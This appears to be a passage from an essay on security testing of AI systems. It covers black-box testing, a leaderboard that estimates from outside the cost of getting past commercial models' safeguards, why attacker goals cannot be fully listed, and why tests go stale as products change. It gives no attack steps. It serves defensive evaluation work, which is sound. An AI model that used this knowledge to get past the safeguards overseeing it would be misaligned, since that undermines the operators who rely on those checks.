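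Outsiders also can't inspect most real systems, but they can often observe an outcome with less access than they would need to compute a gradient. Debenedetti and colleagues learned the date of GitHub Copilot's training data without seeing its code, and Wang and colleagues tested the sign recognition in rented cars by watching the dashboard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated from outside how much it would cost in dollars to find a reliable way past the safeguards of several commercial models, and the estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. After such a test, the system's owner still has to find out which component failed.

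Another difficulty is that attackers can want almost anything, so no list of goals will ever be complete. A list of consequences is easier to finish, because the image-sharing site can do only a limited number of things to a user, such as deleting a picture or suspending an account, and its engineers can look these up in the code. They may still overlook a reason someone would want one of these consequences, or a way of combining several. A test of the model alone avoids having to list goals only by choosing one in advance.

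Finally, a product can change the day after the test, as companies update models, rewrite prompts, connect new tools and alter rules. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose automatically rerunning the important attacks before each change goes live, which is practical for a simulated mailbox but less so for a car. Evtimov and colleagues point out that benchmark scores also go out of date, because a benchmark fixes what attackers can do while real attackers adapt. System tests still go out of date faster, because a system has more parts that can change.

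YouTube's rule for Shorts shows why a system needs a new test when its policy changes. The rule could make the Oakland deputy's trick work even if the matching software hadn't changed. YouTube could have found this out by uploading one vertical video, just over a minute long, with a pop song in the background.
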